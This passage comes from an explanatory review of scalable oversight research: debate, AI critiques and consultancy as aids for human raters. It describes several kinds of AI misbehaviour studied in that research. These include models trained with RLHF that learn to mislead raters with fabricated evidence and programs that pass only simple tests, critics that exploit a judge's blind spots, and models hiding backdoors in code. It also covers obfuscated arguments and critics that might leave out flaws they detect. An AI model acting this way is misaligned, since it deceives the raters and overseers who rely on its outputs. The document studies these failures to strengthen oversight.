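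Judgments moved by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used one of the styles (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = 0.002). A side that would otherwise win half the time would win about 59% of the time if it used a style and 41% if its opponent did. The effect was similar for all four styles, ranging from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity. No single style's effect was statistically significant, because only about 70 readers saw each style.

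The styles worked for a side whether it accused the real culprit or an innocent person. If both sides are equally likely to use them, the styles may barely change average accuracy. But they would still change what a model learns in training, because it would earn some of its reward for style.

The judges also did poorly overall. They were right 63% of the time in stories where the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% in the others, or about 52% if the groups were of similar size. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order, which is plausible because the first speaker won more than half the time in both groups. However, each story kept the same order throughout, so the first speakers in these four stories may have had better cases. Order effects also seem inconsistent across experiments. Carro and colleagues had their debaters write simultaneously because earlier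 evidence suggested that judges favour the second speaker.

The experiment also had no group that judged the stories without a debate, so it can't show whether the debates helped at all.

### Could an opponent have exposed the style?

The most important limitation is that the opponent never responded to the manipulated argument, because Liu and colleagues kept the opponent's turns unchanged from the plain debate. If the new accusation relied on a false dilemma, the opponent could not point this out, because its rebuttal still answered the old accusation. The experiment therefore tested a weakened form of debate. An opponent who could respond might have reduced the 8.6 points, or it might have missed the trick.

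The team also screened the manipulated debates with six language models acting as judges. They kept a debate only if the style changed at least one model's verdict in its favour and none the other way, and otherwise rewrote it. The result is therefore closer to what a persuader could achieve by first testing arguments on other models than to the effect of jargon or length in general. Khan and colleagues did roughly this with best-of-N sampling.

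Four stories are also a small sample. The statistical model treats every participant as independent and doesn't account for differences between stories, so the interval is probably too narrow for claims about debates on other subjects. The verbosity condition also gives the judge an extra reason, which may be a fair one, so it doesn't test style alone. The researchers told the models to use these styles, so the experiment doesn't show that models would learn them in training.

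Some judges seemed to resist the manipulation. About 30% of those who read a manipulated debate correctly named the side that used the style, and they chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Noticing the style may have made them discount it. But they named the side after giving their verdict, so those who had already rejected a side may have been more likely to call it biased.

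Judges who mentioned physical evidence when explaining their choice were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who focused on other things, such as motive or opportunity. In the quarterback story, the mother says she found her son's packed lunch on the kitchen counter, but his friends had already seen it in his locker. A judge who concentrates on a fact like this may be harder to sway with style. Liu and colleagues suggest directing judges to such evidence but have not tested whether it helps.

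### How big an advantage brings judges down to chance?

The Elo formula gives a simple model of a mismatch. Let *t* be the number of rating points that a debater gains by defending the right answer instead of the wrong one. Let *g* be the skill gap, the number of points by which the wrong side's debater is otherwise better. Then:

P(correct verdict) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(*t* − *g*)/400))

If *g* equals *t*, the two advantages cancel and the judge is right half the time. If *g* is larger, the judge is right less than half the time.

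When the debaters are equally skilled, *g* is zero, so we can calculate *t* from the judge's accuracy:

*t* = 400 × log₁₀(accuracy / (1 − accuracy))

At 88% accuracy, *t* is about 346 points. The 8.6-point shift that Liu and colleagues measured corresponds to about 60 points (interval roughly 20 to 100). Only the accuracy between equal debaters in the table comes from the experiments, and the other values come from the model.

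| Judges | Accuracy with equal debaters | Gap at which accuracy falls to 50% | Accuracy if the wrong side is 60 points better | 200 points better | 400 points better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, hidden story with verified quotations (Khan and colleagues) | 88% | 346 points | 84% | 70% | 42% |
| Model judges, same task (Khan and colleagues) | 76% | 200 points | 69% | 50% | 24% |
| People, unfamiliar science topics (Carro and colleagues) | 57.6% | 53 points | 49% | 30% | 12% |

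If the style had as large an effect in these settings as it did in the detective stories, it would do little harm to people who had verified quotations, but people judging the science topics would do no better than chance.

The model also shows why more persuasive debaters can help or hurt. Suppose an older model has a rating of 20 when it defends a right answer and −20 when it defends a wrong one, and a newer model has ratings of 300 and 150. These numbers are invented, but they follow the pattern Khan and colleagues found. When two copies of the older model debate, the judge picks the right answer 56% of the time. With two copies of the newer model, the judge is right 70% of the time. But if the newer model defends the wrong answer against the older one, the judge is right only 32% of the time.

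Average accuracy can hide the fact that a persuasive opponent does the most damage on subtle errors, where raters most need help. An average of about 88% could come from 80 easy questions, on which defending the truth gives a 600-point advantage, and 20 subtle ones, on which it gives none. If the wrong side gains 60 points by arguing better, accuracy falls only from 97% to 96% on the easy questions, but from 50% to 41% on the subtle ones.

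This model also assumes that persuasiveness is a single quantity that affects every judge equally. Khan and colleagues found that different language-model judges produced different ratings from the same debates, and stronger judges separated good debaters from bad ones more clearly. A gap in persuasiveness measured with one judge may be much larger or smaller with another.

### Ratings of judges against debaters

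Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, also use Elo ratings to study debate, but they rate the judge against the debaters, not the debaters against each other. The judge and debaters are all language models. The judge wins a point if it picks the right answer, and otherwise the debaters win it. They then compare these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots.

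On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters did not fool judges more often. The pattern was similar on two other datasets. On a fourth, the ability of judges and debaters made little difference. Engels and colleagues call this promising for oversight, since a good judge might stay effective against very persuasive debaters.

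But the debate format partly explains the flat rating for debaters, because when both debaters become more persuasive, one of them is still arguing for the truth, and much of the improvement cancels out. The researchers note that models might argue better for certain positions whether or not those positions are true, and they leave this problem out of their study. Their result therefore fits the finding by Khan and colleagues that matched improvement doesn't hurt model judges, but it doesn't show what happens when only the wrong side improves.

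The study's headline figure for debate is a 51.7% success rate when the overseen model is 400 points more capable. This is the success rate for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a still stronger one, and so on, and every step has to succeed. It is not how often a judge picks the right answer in a debate. Three steps that each succeed 80% of the time, for example, all succeed only 51% of the time. The corresponding figures for the study's other three games were between 9.4% and 13.5%.

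One of those games is closer to a mismatch. A model hides a backdoor (a secret flaw that its author can trigger) in a program, and another model inspects the code without hearing from an opponent. Greater ability helped the attacker more than the inspector, mainly because more of the stronger attackers' backdoors worked. Stronger models were no better at hiding the backdoors that worked.

### When the evaluated model can answer its critic

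The model being evaluated may also reply to its critic and argue better. In the bridge example, the model that wrote the summary might fluently defend "all traffic" as a fair paraphrase, and the rater would have to decide between them. No published experiment with human raters appears to have tested how they do in this situation. In OpenAI's 2022 and 2024 experiments, raters read critiques that nobody had answered.

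In the earlier hypothetical example of a critic and 100 outputs, 40 of them flawed, the rater believed 80% of the real flaws that the critic named and 20% of the invented ones. Under the logistic model, this corresponds to an advantage of about 241 points for whichever side is right.

Assuming those figures describe a critic and an author (the model that wrote the output) that argue equally well, the table shows what happens if one of them is 200 points better.

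| | Critic 200 points better | Equally skilled | Author 200 points better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real flaws that the rater believes | 93% | 80% | 56% |
| Invented flaws that the rater believes | 44% | 20% | 7% |
| Flawed outputs still approved (of 40) | 6 | 8 | 12 |
| Good outputs wrongly rejected (of 60) | 13 | 6 | 2 |
| Correct verdicts (of 100) | 81 | 86 | 86 |
| Correct verdicts if only 10 outputs are flawed | 79 | 89 | 94 |

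A more persuasive author doesn't lower the rater's accuracy here, and raises it when few outputs are flawed, because the author persuades the rater to dismiss invented flaws as well as real ones. But the rater also approves 12 flawed outputs instead of 8. Researchers who measured only accuracy could therefore conclude that letting the model reply was harmless, even though it had weakened the check on wrong outputs. A very persuasive critic has the opposite effect and can leave the rater worse off than with no help, because the rater believes too many invented flaws.

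The calculation assumes that a reply only makes the author more or less convincing. In practice, a reply may also contain something the rater can check, such as the line of code that handles the case the critic complained about. That would help the rater tell real flaws from invented ones.

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had weaker models judge stronger ones on code, logic and mathematics, and found that debate beat consultancy only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. An earlier version of the paper reported that most of the gain came from the critic's first message and that removing the rebuttals changed almost nothing. If the same holds for people, the author's reply may matter less than whether the critic finds the flaw and explains it clearly. But a model judge may be swayed by different things than a person, so this needs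 testing with human raters.

The critic can also be the more persuasive side. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tested debate in reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model does the rating instead of a person. A weaker model judged an author and a critic, and critics learned to exploit the judge's blind spots. Limits of at most 150 words on the critics' messages stopped this in the experiments. But a short limit also keeps an honest critic from explaining a subtle error in enough detail for the judge to understand it.

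## Can a critic or debater expose an error buried in a long argument?

In a long argument, a critic may detect that the conclusion is wrong but be unable to find the faulty step and show it to the judge. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. It came up in experiments with people, but nearly all the work on solving it has been theoretical or has used model judges.

### An argument that neither side can fault

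In 2020 OpenAI tested debate on physics questions with human debaters and human judges. Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that dishonest debaters kept finding ways to win, and that the team changed the rules in response. For example, some debaters used a vague term and later chose whichever meaning suited them. The team then let the opponent question a copy of the debater that had not seen the later part of the debate. Because a human debater can't be copied, a teammate who had read only the earlier part answered instead.

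The online workers the team first hired as judges were often inattentive or reasoned poorly. The team then accepted only people who got all five critical-reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the judges would be careful but not experts.

The team found no fix for obfuscated arguments. To make one, a debater defending a false claim F picks a statement A that both debaters think is 50% likely to be true, and argues "A" and "if A, then F". If A is true, the second part is false, and if A is false, the first part is. The opponent knows that one of the two is false but can't say which. The debater then defends each part in the same way with a new 50% statement. This gives four claims, then eight, and after seven rounds 128, exactly one of which is false.

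The statements in a physics debate have to sound relevant, so the debater picks claims that would probably be true if its answer were right and would have about a 50% chance of being true if it were wrong. Barnes and Christiano thought they could build such arguments for every physics question they had been studying. They give examples but no success rates, and they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

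An honest debater can tell the judge that the argument looks suspicious. But a dishonest debater can claim that a long, complicated argument has a flaw somewhere even when it is correct, so the judge has to decide whether an opponent would have found a flaw if there were one. Sometimes the honest debater can explain its suspicion, but often the suspicion comes from having solved many similar problems, and that experience is hard to convey to a layperson in a debate.

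*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how a developer might argue that debate had made a model safe. It still treats obfuscated arguments as the main threat to its claim that a debate reaches the same result as a much longer check would.

### One false step in a hundred

Suppose an AI defends a wrong answer with a 100-step argument in which exactly one step is false. Each step depends on further reasoning, so the debate has time to settle only one. The opponent picks the step, and the judge always rules on it correctly.

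| What the opponent knows | Chance that the judge sees the error |
|---|---|
| Which step is false | 100% |
| That it is one of ten particular steps | 10% |
| Only that the conclusion is wrong | 1% |

With an opponent of the last kind, the wrong answer survives 99 debates out of 100. The judge also learns almost nothing from a failed challenge. If the judge initially thinks the argument is equally likely to be sound or to have one false step, finding that the challenged step is correct raises the probability that the argument is sound from 50% to 50.3%. That probability reaches 67% after 50 different steps have been found correct, and 91% after 90.

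If 20 of an argument's 100 steps were false, challenging one random step would have a 20% chance of finding an error, and challenging ten different random steps would have a more than 90% chance of finding at least one. Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust an argument only if random challenges would be likely to find its flaws, either because it is short or because it would take many errors to make it fail. They think many important decisions rest on long arguments that a few errors could make fail.

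### Why confidence in each step is not confidence in the conclusion

The chance that a 100-step argument holds depends on how the doubts about its steps are related. A judge who finds each step 99% likely to be right might overlook this and feel almost sure of the conclusion.

| Relation between the doubts | Chance that each step is right | Chance that all 100 are right |
|---|---|---|
| One misunderstanding would spoil every step or none | 99% | 99% |
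| Each step can fail independently | 99% | 37% |
| Exactly one step is false, and nobody knows which | 99% | 0% |

An obfuscated argument belongs in the last row, but a judge can't tell which row applies by looking at one step at a time. Even if errors are independent, each step must be 99.9% likely to be right for the whole argument to be 90% likely to be right, and few human judges can tell 99% from 99.9%. In one of the honest arguments from the physics debates, the debaters' largest disagreement about a final claim was about 100% versus 96%. Barnes and Christiano concede that judges often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which is probably unreasonable.

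### Writing out every step

One solution is to require an argument that the opponent can check in full. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a protocol in which one model writes out all its reasoning in steps small enough for a person to judge. The other model reads every step and names one it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. In the 100-step example, the opponent checks 100 steps and the judge checks one. With a million steps, the judge would still check only one, but the opponent would have more to check.

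Human judgments are often uncertain, so a second version of the protocol has the first model predict them. Suppose the model is reviewing studies of caffeine and learning and leaves one out, predicting that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in it. If the opponent objects, raters look at that study, and the first model wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to three quarters.

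The proof guarantees that the right side wins at least 60% of such debates, and repeating a debate raises that figure. It also guarantees that the number of human judgments doesn't grow with the length of the argument. But with the constants in the published protocol, settling one objection takes about 20 million judgments, even when a small shift in the raters' opinions changes the conclusion's probability by at most the same amount. The number rises with the square of the conclusion's sensitivity to such shifts.

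The protocol also assumes that the models can predict human judgments very accurately, and that those judgments are right. The theory defines correctness by human judgment, so a wrong step that fools most people would pass. Brown-Cohen and his coauthors leave open what happens when people are wrong about some of the steps.

The biggest limitation of this approach is that someone has to write out the full argument. A model that wrote a large program, for example, would have to document why every piece of it works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 forum post, points out that the version a person can judge may be far too long to produce even when the AI's own reasoning is short. The post explains that debaters would then have to explore only one path through it, which brings back the original problem. Barnes and Christiano had already noted that with enough computing power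 to write out and check every step, a developer could simply run a model trained to imitate a human checker over the whole argument.

### An opponent who doesn't have to find the error

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) change the opponent's task. One model, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims, and its opponent, the estimator, gives the probability that each claim is true. The prover then picks one claim and bets that the estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues on that claim until it reaches something a person can judge. If the prover bet in the right direction, it earns more the further off the estimate was.

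In a simplified, one-round version of the 100-step example, the estimator estimates that exactly one step is false and that each step is 99% likely to be true. These estimates are consistent, as in the last row of the table above. The prover can only pick a step and bet that 99% is too low. It gains 0.01 points if the step is true and loses 0.99 if the step is false. Over 100 debates, it will on average gain 0.01 points 99 times and lose 0.99 once, so the obfuscated argument gains it nothing overall, even though the estimator never found the error.

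If all 100 steps are true and a dishonest estimator gives the same probabilities, the prover gains 0.01 points per debate, or one point over 100 debates. This advantage is so small that a single debate reveals little about who is right. The guarantee therefore concerns what training rewards on average, and would be of little help to a human rater deciding whether to approve one particular answer.

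The reward for honesty is so small here because a correct 100-step argument fails if any one step fails. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this fragility with ρ. If each claim's probability of being right drops by a small amount, the conclusion's probability drops by at most ρ times that amount. For a chain of 100 steps, ρ is 100. In their contrasting example, two thirds of studies support a drug. A quarter of those supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim that most studies support it, so ρ is 4. With one layer of claims, training needs very roughly ρ debates to get a useful signal, and each further layer multiplies the number of debates by ρ.

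The protocol thus works much better for conclusions that rest on a lot of overlapping evidence than for proofs. When an honest prover has only a fragile argument, the protocol rejects it, which is safe but makes some true answers lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using software to check the mathematical parts and debate for the rest.

The computation the estimator needs in the proof also grows exponentially with the number of claims per round, so handling 100 claims at once would be infeasible and the prover would have to split the argument over several rounds. A July 2026 revision of the paper corrected an error in the main theorem that came from an earlier definition of fragility. The paper leaves experiments with language models to future work, and no published test with human judges appears to exist. Theorists are also asking whether the opponent is needed, and *How to Avoid Debate*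 (2026) develops protocols of this kind with a single prover.

### Getting the models to settle their disagreement

Models can also narrow down their disagreement before the judge gets involved. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, took hard multiple-choice questions on which two models had given different answers, one of them right. The models spent up to five turns looking for the crux, the specific point on which their disagreement depended. Either could switch to the other's answer, whereas in the comparison debate each had to keep defending its own.

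All the judges were language models much weaker than the two models they were judging. Over 620 cases, they were right 62.1% of the time after the collaborative discussion and 49.2% of the time after a debate. Discussion's overall advantage was 12.9 percentage points, but it was 21.3 points for one pair of models and 4.3 for the other.

This gives little evidence that a weak judge can decide correctly once the models have isolated the crux, because the judge rarely had to choose between competing answers. The two models ended in agreement in all but 12 cases, and the judge accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. The 62.1% therefore almost entirely reflects how often the two models reached agreement on the right answer. Always accepting the answer of the better model in each pair would have scored 64.6%.

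The baseline was also weak. One of the two answers was always right, so a judge guessing at random would have matched debate's 49.2%. Judges who read a separate case from each model, with no exchange between the models, scored 57.0%. Stronger judges did about three points better with debate than with collaboration. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the models are basically honest. Nothing in this protocol would make a model concede if it knowingly defended an obfuscated argument, and if both models made the same mistake, the judge would have no disagreement to examine.

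### Giving the judge a few checks

Judges could also check some steps themselves, but people make mistakes when they check. Consider a judge who wrongly faults 2% of correct steps and misses 2% of false ones. After checking one random step of a 100-step argument, this judge would reject a sound argument 2% of the time and an argument with one false step about 3% of the time, so the check barely distinguishes the two.

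*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* works out how many checks such a person needs. The person checks randomly chosen parts of a claim, rejects it at the first failure, and accepts it once enough checks have passed. Each passed check multiplies the evidence for the claim by

1 / (1 − *c* × *d*)

where *c* is the chance that the person does the check correctly and *d* is the chance that a correct check exposes a false claim. To keep the risk of accepting a false claim below 5%, the evidence has to reach 20.

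Suppose a person does 99% of checks correctly. If a false argument may have just one bad step in 100, *d* is 1% and the person needs 302 random checks, so reading all 100 steps would be quicker. A sound argument also has to pass every check, and the theory guarantees only about a 5% chance that it will. If false arguments always had at least 20 bad steps in 100, 14 checks would be enough, and the guaranteed chance would rise to 87%.

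Some tasks have a structure that makes a single error easy to detect. For example, a person can check the product of two large tables of numbers by multiplying both sides by a random list of zeros and ones. Each check catches any error at least half the time, so five independent checks miss it at most about 3% of the time. Nobody knows how to do the same for an ordinary argument in words. The study's simulations used a model as the checker, so its figures for human reliability are assumptions.

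A small experiment posted on an AI safety forum in 2026 suggests that a few checks can even make judges less accurate. Two copies of a language model debated 106 questions about invented countries, three times each. Model judges, who had not read the descriptions of those countries, could make a limited number of checks by asking another model yes-or-no questions about the text. The stronger judge picked the wrong side in 1.9% of debates with no checks, 8.8% with one, 9.4% with two, and 5.3% with five. It made no mistakes with 20 checks, though in only 39 debates. The weaker judge's error rate also rose, from 18.6% with no checks to 26.1% with two.

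The weaker judge usually went wrong by confirming something true but irrelevant that the dishonest debater had said, and then trusting that debater. The stronger judge more often asked about a true statement and got a misleading "no" because the wording included a detail that the text didn't mention. Better answers might fix the stronger judge's problem. People could easily make the weaker judge's mistake too, but nobody appears to have run this experiment with human judges.

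*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites a 2020 experiment in which each person saw and judged only one step of a longer argument, and the researchers combined the verdicts. This exposed some invalid arguments, but people disagreed widely about individual steps, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

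## Does it matter whether an output misleads on purpose or by mistake?

A good critique of a false sentence in a summary would have the same wording whether the model misread the text, learned in training that raters overlook such sentences, or wrote the sentence to fool them. The origin still matters because it affects how hard the flaw is to see, whether the assistant knows about it, and whether the assistant has a reason not to point it out.

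Experimenters rarely know why a model got something wrong, so they test aids for raters on substitutes for real deception, such as flaws that people insert deliberately or wrong answers that a model is instructed to defend. How far the results apply to real deception depends on how closely the substitutes resemble it.

### Honest mistakes

Some honest mistakes are slips that the model would notice on a second look, while others come from false beliefs and would recur every time. A critic can catch slips even if it is a copy of the evaluated model, because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries than smaller models, even though raters found less to fault in the larger models' summaries. The pattern was less consistent on artificial tasks such as adding six-digit numbers, and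 the team saw no strong reason to think the pattern would always hold.

A copy of the model is much less useful against a false belief, because it probably holds the same belief. This may partly explain why critiques did not help contractors with the hard programming problems in McAleese and colleagues' 2024 experiment. The team blames the small amount of computation behind each critique, but ChatGPT and the critic came from the same family of models, and a shared gap in ability would have produced the same result.

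Suppose that 60 of 100 wrong outputs are slips and 40 come from false beliefs. If the critic is a copy of the model that wrote them, and it catches 80% of the slips and 5% of the false beliefs, it catches 50 flaws in total. A different model might catch only 70% of the slips but share half of the false beliefs. If it catches the other 20, its total is 62. A slightly weaker critic with different blind spots can therefore be more useful than a copy.

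Debates between copies of a model have a related problem. If the model believes the wrong answer, one copy has to argue for the right answer without believing it. Kenton and colleagues tested debates like this with language models as judges. They first asked the debating model, Google's Gemini Pro 1.5, each question without any debate and treated its answer as its choice. They then compared open consultancy with open debate, in which one copy defended that choice and another defended the alternative.

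When the model had chosen wrongly, judges did much better with open debate than with open consultancy. When it had chosen rightly, they did slightly worse, because the opponent talked some of them out of a correct answer. Let *r* be the share of questions on which the model's own choice is right, *x* the accuracy that judges lose on those questions by hearing a debate, and *y* the accuracy they gain on the others. Debate raises average accuracy only if

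(1 − *r*) × *y* > *r* × *x*

For debate to give higher average accuracy than open consultancy on questions with a hidden text, where the model was right 88% of the time, its advantage when the model was wrong had to be more than seven times its disadvantage when the model was right. The ratio had to exceed about five on other text-only questions (84%) and about 2.4 on questions with images (71%). Open consultancy gave higher average accuracy on the hidden-text questions, and the strongest judge did about equally well with either method on the rest. Kenton and colleagues argue that noticing the stronger model's mistakes probably matters most for training, and debate was clearly better at that.

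### Errors that survive because raters miss them

Wen and colleagues describe their 2024 study as the first systematic test of whether ordinary RLHF teaches a model to get people to accept wrong outputs. In one task, a model answered a two-choice question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,800 words) and argued for its answer. The wrong option was the one people had found most tempting. In the other task, a model wrote a Python program to solve a competition-style problem, and the program counted as correct only if it passed every official test (34 on average).

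The team used RLHF to further train small open models with about 7 billion parameters each. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on arguments about the same kind of question and the other on users' votes on Chatbot Arena. There weren't enough human ratings of programs to train a reward model for the programming task, so they rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests. They chose this rule after seeing that people usually checked programs by writing two or three simple tests.

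Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, rated the answers and had three minutes for each. Ten computer science and engineering students rated the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could write tests and run the code. All raters worked without critiques or debates and earned more for correct verdicts. They didn't know whether an output came from before or after RLHF, and they never saw the same question twice.

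| Task and reward | Change in approval after RLHF | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that raters approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, reward from two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

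The models hardly got better at the tasks. With the Chatbot Arena reward, correctness fell by 1.8 points while approval rose by 9.4. The last column covers only questions that both versions got wrong.

Raters tried at least as hard on the model's outputs after RLHF as before. They used the full three minutes on answers from both versions of the model, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Depending on the setup, 71% to 90% of raters made more errors with the trained model. The evidence is weaker for programs, where there were only ten raters and the p-value was 0.049.

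RLHF improved the model's arguments in ways that had little to do with the truth. Before that, the model might start by defending one answer and end up defending the other, which raters noticed. Afterwards its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one case, a rater agreed with a wrong answer about academic publishing because the model defended it with a long quotation full of economic statistics, which Wen and colleagues describe as fabricated.

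The programs also became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching, so raters relied more on their own tests. The wrong programs often passed those tests. For one problem, the original model's program passed 58% of the official tests, but a rater could see the mistake in a clearly separate function. The trained model's program passed only 27% of the official tests but every test the rater wrote.

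The team also trained models with the answer key as the reward. These models did get more answers right, and their wrong outputs fooled raters far less often than those of models trained with imperfect rewards. This is good evidence that the imperfect reward, rather than RLHF in general, caused the problem.

The experiment's three-minute time limit may have left raters little choice but to trust the argument, since a person who reads 250 words a minute gets through about a fifth of one of these passages in that time. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the limit. They list only the question and the answer options as the question-answering model's input, which suggests it often had to answer without the passage and invent its evidence. A model with the passage would have had more opportunity to earn its reward honestly.

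The programming reward is also unusual. Programs that pass simple tests and fail hard ones are close to what the team rewarded, so it's not surprising that the model learned to write them. In the team's defence, the reward's correlation with raters' verdicts (0.59) was almost as high as the correlation between raters (0.63), and higher than that of the full set of official tests (0.49).

### Would critiques or debates catch these errors?

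Wen and colleagues gave their raters no help, so their study doesn't show whether critiques or debates would have undone the damage. They write that most research on helping raters hasn't tested its methods on misleading errors, and they name Saunders and colleagues as an exception.

Critiques could become more useful after this kind of training, because raters miss more flawed outputs on their own. In the earlier example, where raters alone missed half of the flawed outputs, critiques helped only if more than a quarter of the outputs were flawed. With the same critic and the programming raters' miss rate of 29.6% before RLHF, critiques help only if more than 36% of outputs are flawed. After RLHF, their miss rate was 47.9%, which lowers the threshold to 26%.

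But the critic may also become less effective. If the chance that it names a real flaw and convinces the rater falls from the example's 60% to below about 37%, critiques catch fewer additional flaws than they did before RLHF. A program that is hard for people to read may also be hard for a critic, and critics that learn from raters, as the 2022 critic did, may miss the same flaws raters do.

Debate would probably help with some of these errors more than others. Software that marks genuine quotations, as in the hidden-story debates, would immediately expose an invented one. Wen and colleagues also found genuine quotations taken out of context, which the software would miss but an opponent could expose if it had read the passage and could find the missing context.

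The natural bugs in the 2024 study came from ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human ratings, so some of them may have survived training because they misled raters. But the test set contained only bugs that a rater had already caught, so it excluded the most misleading ones. The same team came closest to testing critiques on such errors in an experiment on answers that a first rater had called "flawless". But nobody had checked those answers against a key, so it's hard to know how many of the problems that second raters reported were real, or whether training had made any of them harder to see.

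### Flaws that people plant

Saunders and colleagues asked the people who wrote the misleading summaries to make them clearly wrong but slow to check. A writer might contradict a detail deep in the text, or leave out something important that a reader would easily overlook. The flaws had to be severe, and writers tried to vary them. Each writer recorded the intended flaws, usually just one, and later checked whether other raters had found them.

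Raters found the planted flaw 27% of the time without critiques and 45% of the time with them. Each figure has a standard error of 5 points, so the 18-point gain is probably not due to chance. (The paper's introduction gives the increase as 50%, but these figures make it two thirds.) This is the most direct evidence that critiques help people with deliberately misleading text. However, even with eight critiques and no time limit, raters missed more than half of the planted flaws.

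The experiment can't show whether critiques work better on deliberate flaws than on natural ones. Critiques increased the number of flaws that raters reported in all three kinds of summary, but only the misleading summaries had a known flaw to find. The number of flaws reported, most of them minor, isn't comparable with the chance of finding one particular severe flaw.

McAleese and colleagues found that contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human-written ones more often on planted bugs (over 80% of the time) than on natural ones (62.8%). The planted bugs were also more severe, and people reviewing code alone gave a complete account of the problems less often when the bugs were planted. So AI help seems more useful against deliberate sabotage than against ordinary mistakes.

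There are less encouraging explanations, though. Both preference rates compare the critic with a person, so the critic's rate rises when the person does worse, and the natural bugs were all ones that a person had caught. The critic had also trained mostly on planted bugs, and it did better relative to ordinary ChatGPT on those than on natural ones. McAleese and colleagues report that it learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. On natural bugs, the version without the search procedure could be less thorough than ChatGPT.

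A planted bug may also be easier to name, because the contractor who planted it described it and it probably sits in one place. But this explains less of the gap than it seems to, because each natural bug in the test was also described by the rater who caught it. Since the test contains only errors that somebody could put into words, a critic would probably do worse on errors spread across many lines of a program, which McAleese and colleagues say they haven't investigated.

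A known bug also makes the experiment easier to run. Contractors agreed more about whether a critique mentioned the known bug than about any other question on the form, such as whether it contained a nitpick. Researchers therefore get their clearest results on the errors that are easiest to describe.

A planted bug was kept only if the critic missed it at least once in three attempts, a rule that removed mostly the very easy bugs. A bug that the critic catches with probability *q* on each attempt passes the rule with probability 1 − *q*³. A bug that the critic catches half the time therefore passes 87.5% of the time, and one that it catches 90% of the time still passes 27% of the time. A model trying to hide a bug could test it against the critic many more than three times.

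### When the assistant is a copy of the evaluated model

A developer may want a copy of the evaluated model as the critic, because a weaker critic might not understand the output. Saunders and colleagues trained one model both to write summaries and to criticise them, so that the critic could recognise any mistake that the writer could. This helps if the critic reports the mistakes it recognises. But if the writer misled the rater deliberately, a copy may have the same goal and leave the flaw out of its critique.

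A critic trying to mislead raters could list eight minor flaws, all real, and leave out the one that matters. Raters would report more flaws than they would alone, so an experiment that counted flaws would record a success. Measuring how often raters find a planted flaw avoids this problem, but only if the evaluated model plants it. In the 2022 and 2024 experiments, people planted the flaws, so the critic had no part in the deception. McAleese and colleagues suggest training models to insert the bugs, mainly because these bugs would look more like a model's natural errors.

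Saunders and colleagues tried to measure how much information a model has about an output's flaws but leaves out of its critiques. They used two methods to choose the better of two answers to the same question. In the first, the model estimated how likely each answer was to contain a flaw, and the team chose the answer with the lower estimate. In the second, the model wrote a critique of each answer, a person judged whether the critiques were valid and how serious the flaws were, and the team chose the answer with the less serious flaw. If the first method picks better answers than the second, the model has some information that its critiques leave out.

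The estimates picked better answers for summaries and a type of logic puzzle, but worse ones for addition and a reading-comprehension task. For summaries, the gap stayed about the same as the models got larger, so larger models didn't get better at stating everything they could detect. Saunders and colleagues conclude that even large models may have knowledge that they "cannot or do not articulate as critiques".

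This measure doesn't distinguish models that cannot report a flaw from models that do not, which matters for judging whether they deceive on purpose. A model might estimate that a summary is flawed because it reads like the work of a careless writer, without knowing what the flaw is. A model that knew the flaw and chose not to report it would produce the same gap between detecting and reporting flaws. There is no evidence that the 2022 models were deliberately withholding flaws, and the first explanation is much more likely for them.

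Measuring the gap between a model's estimates and its critiques can also miss some of what the model knows. McAleese and colleagues trained models to classify code as sabotaged or not. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. The team concluded that training a classifier isn't enough to find out what a model knows. A small gap therefore doesn't show that the critic has reported everything, because the estimates may leave things out too.

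Critiques have one advantage over estimates here. If no person knows about a common security hole, people will label code that contains it as safe, and a classifier trained on those labels will do the same. A critic could still point out the hole, and a person might be able to confirm it after an explanation. Saunders and colleagues make this argument for training critics where no correct labels exist. The approach fails if the critic detects the hole but doesn't report it.

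Debate gives a copy of the evaluated model a reason to point out its opponent's misleading claims, provided that the copies compete rather than cooperate. A developer can also use a different model as the critic or opponent. It is less likely to share the evaluated model's goals and blind spots, but if it's much weaker, the evaluated model may out-argue it.

### Ordering a model to argue for a wrong answer

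Most debate and consultancy experiments represent deception by telling a model to defend a wrong answer. The model has no goal of its own and doesn't decide when to deceive. Assigning the deception makes the experiments easier to run, but it probably changes how convincing the deception is.

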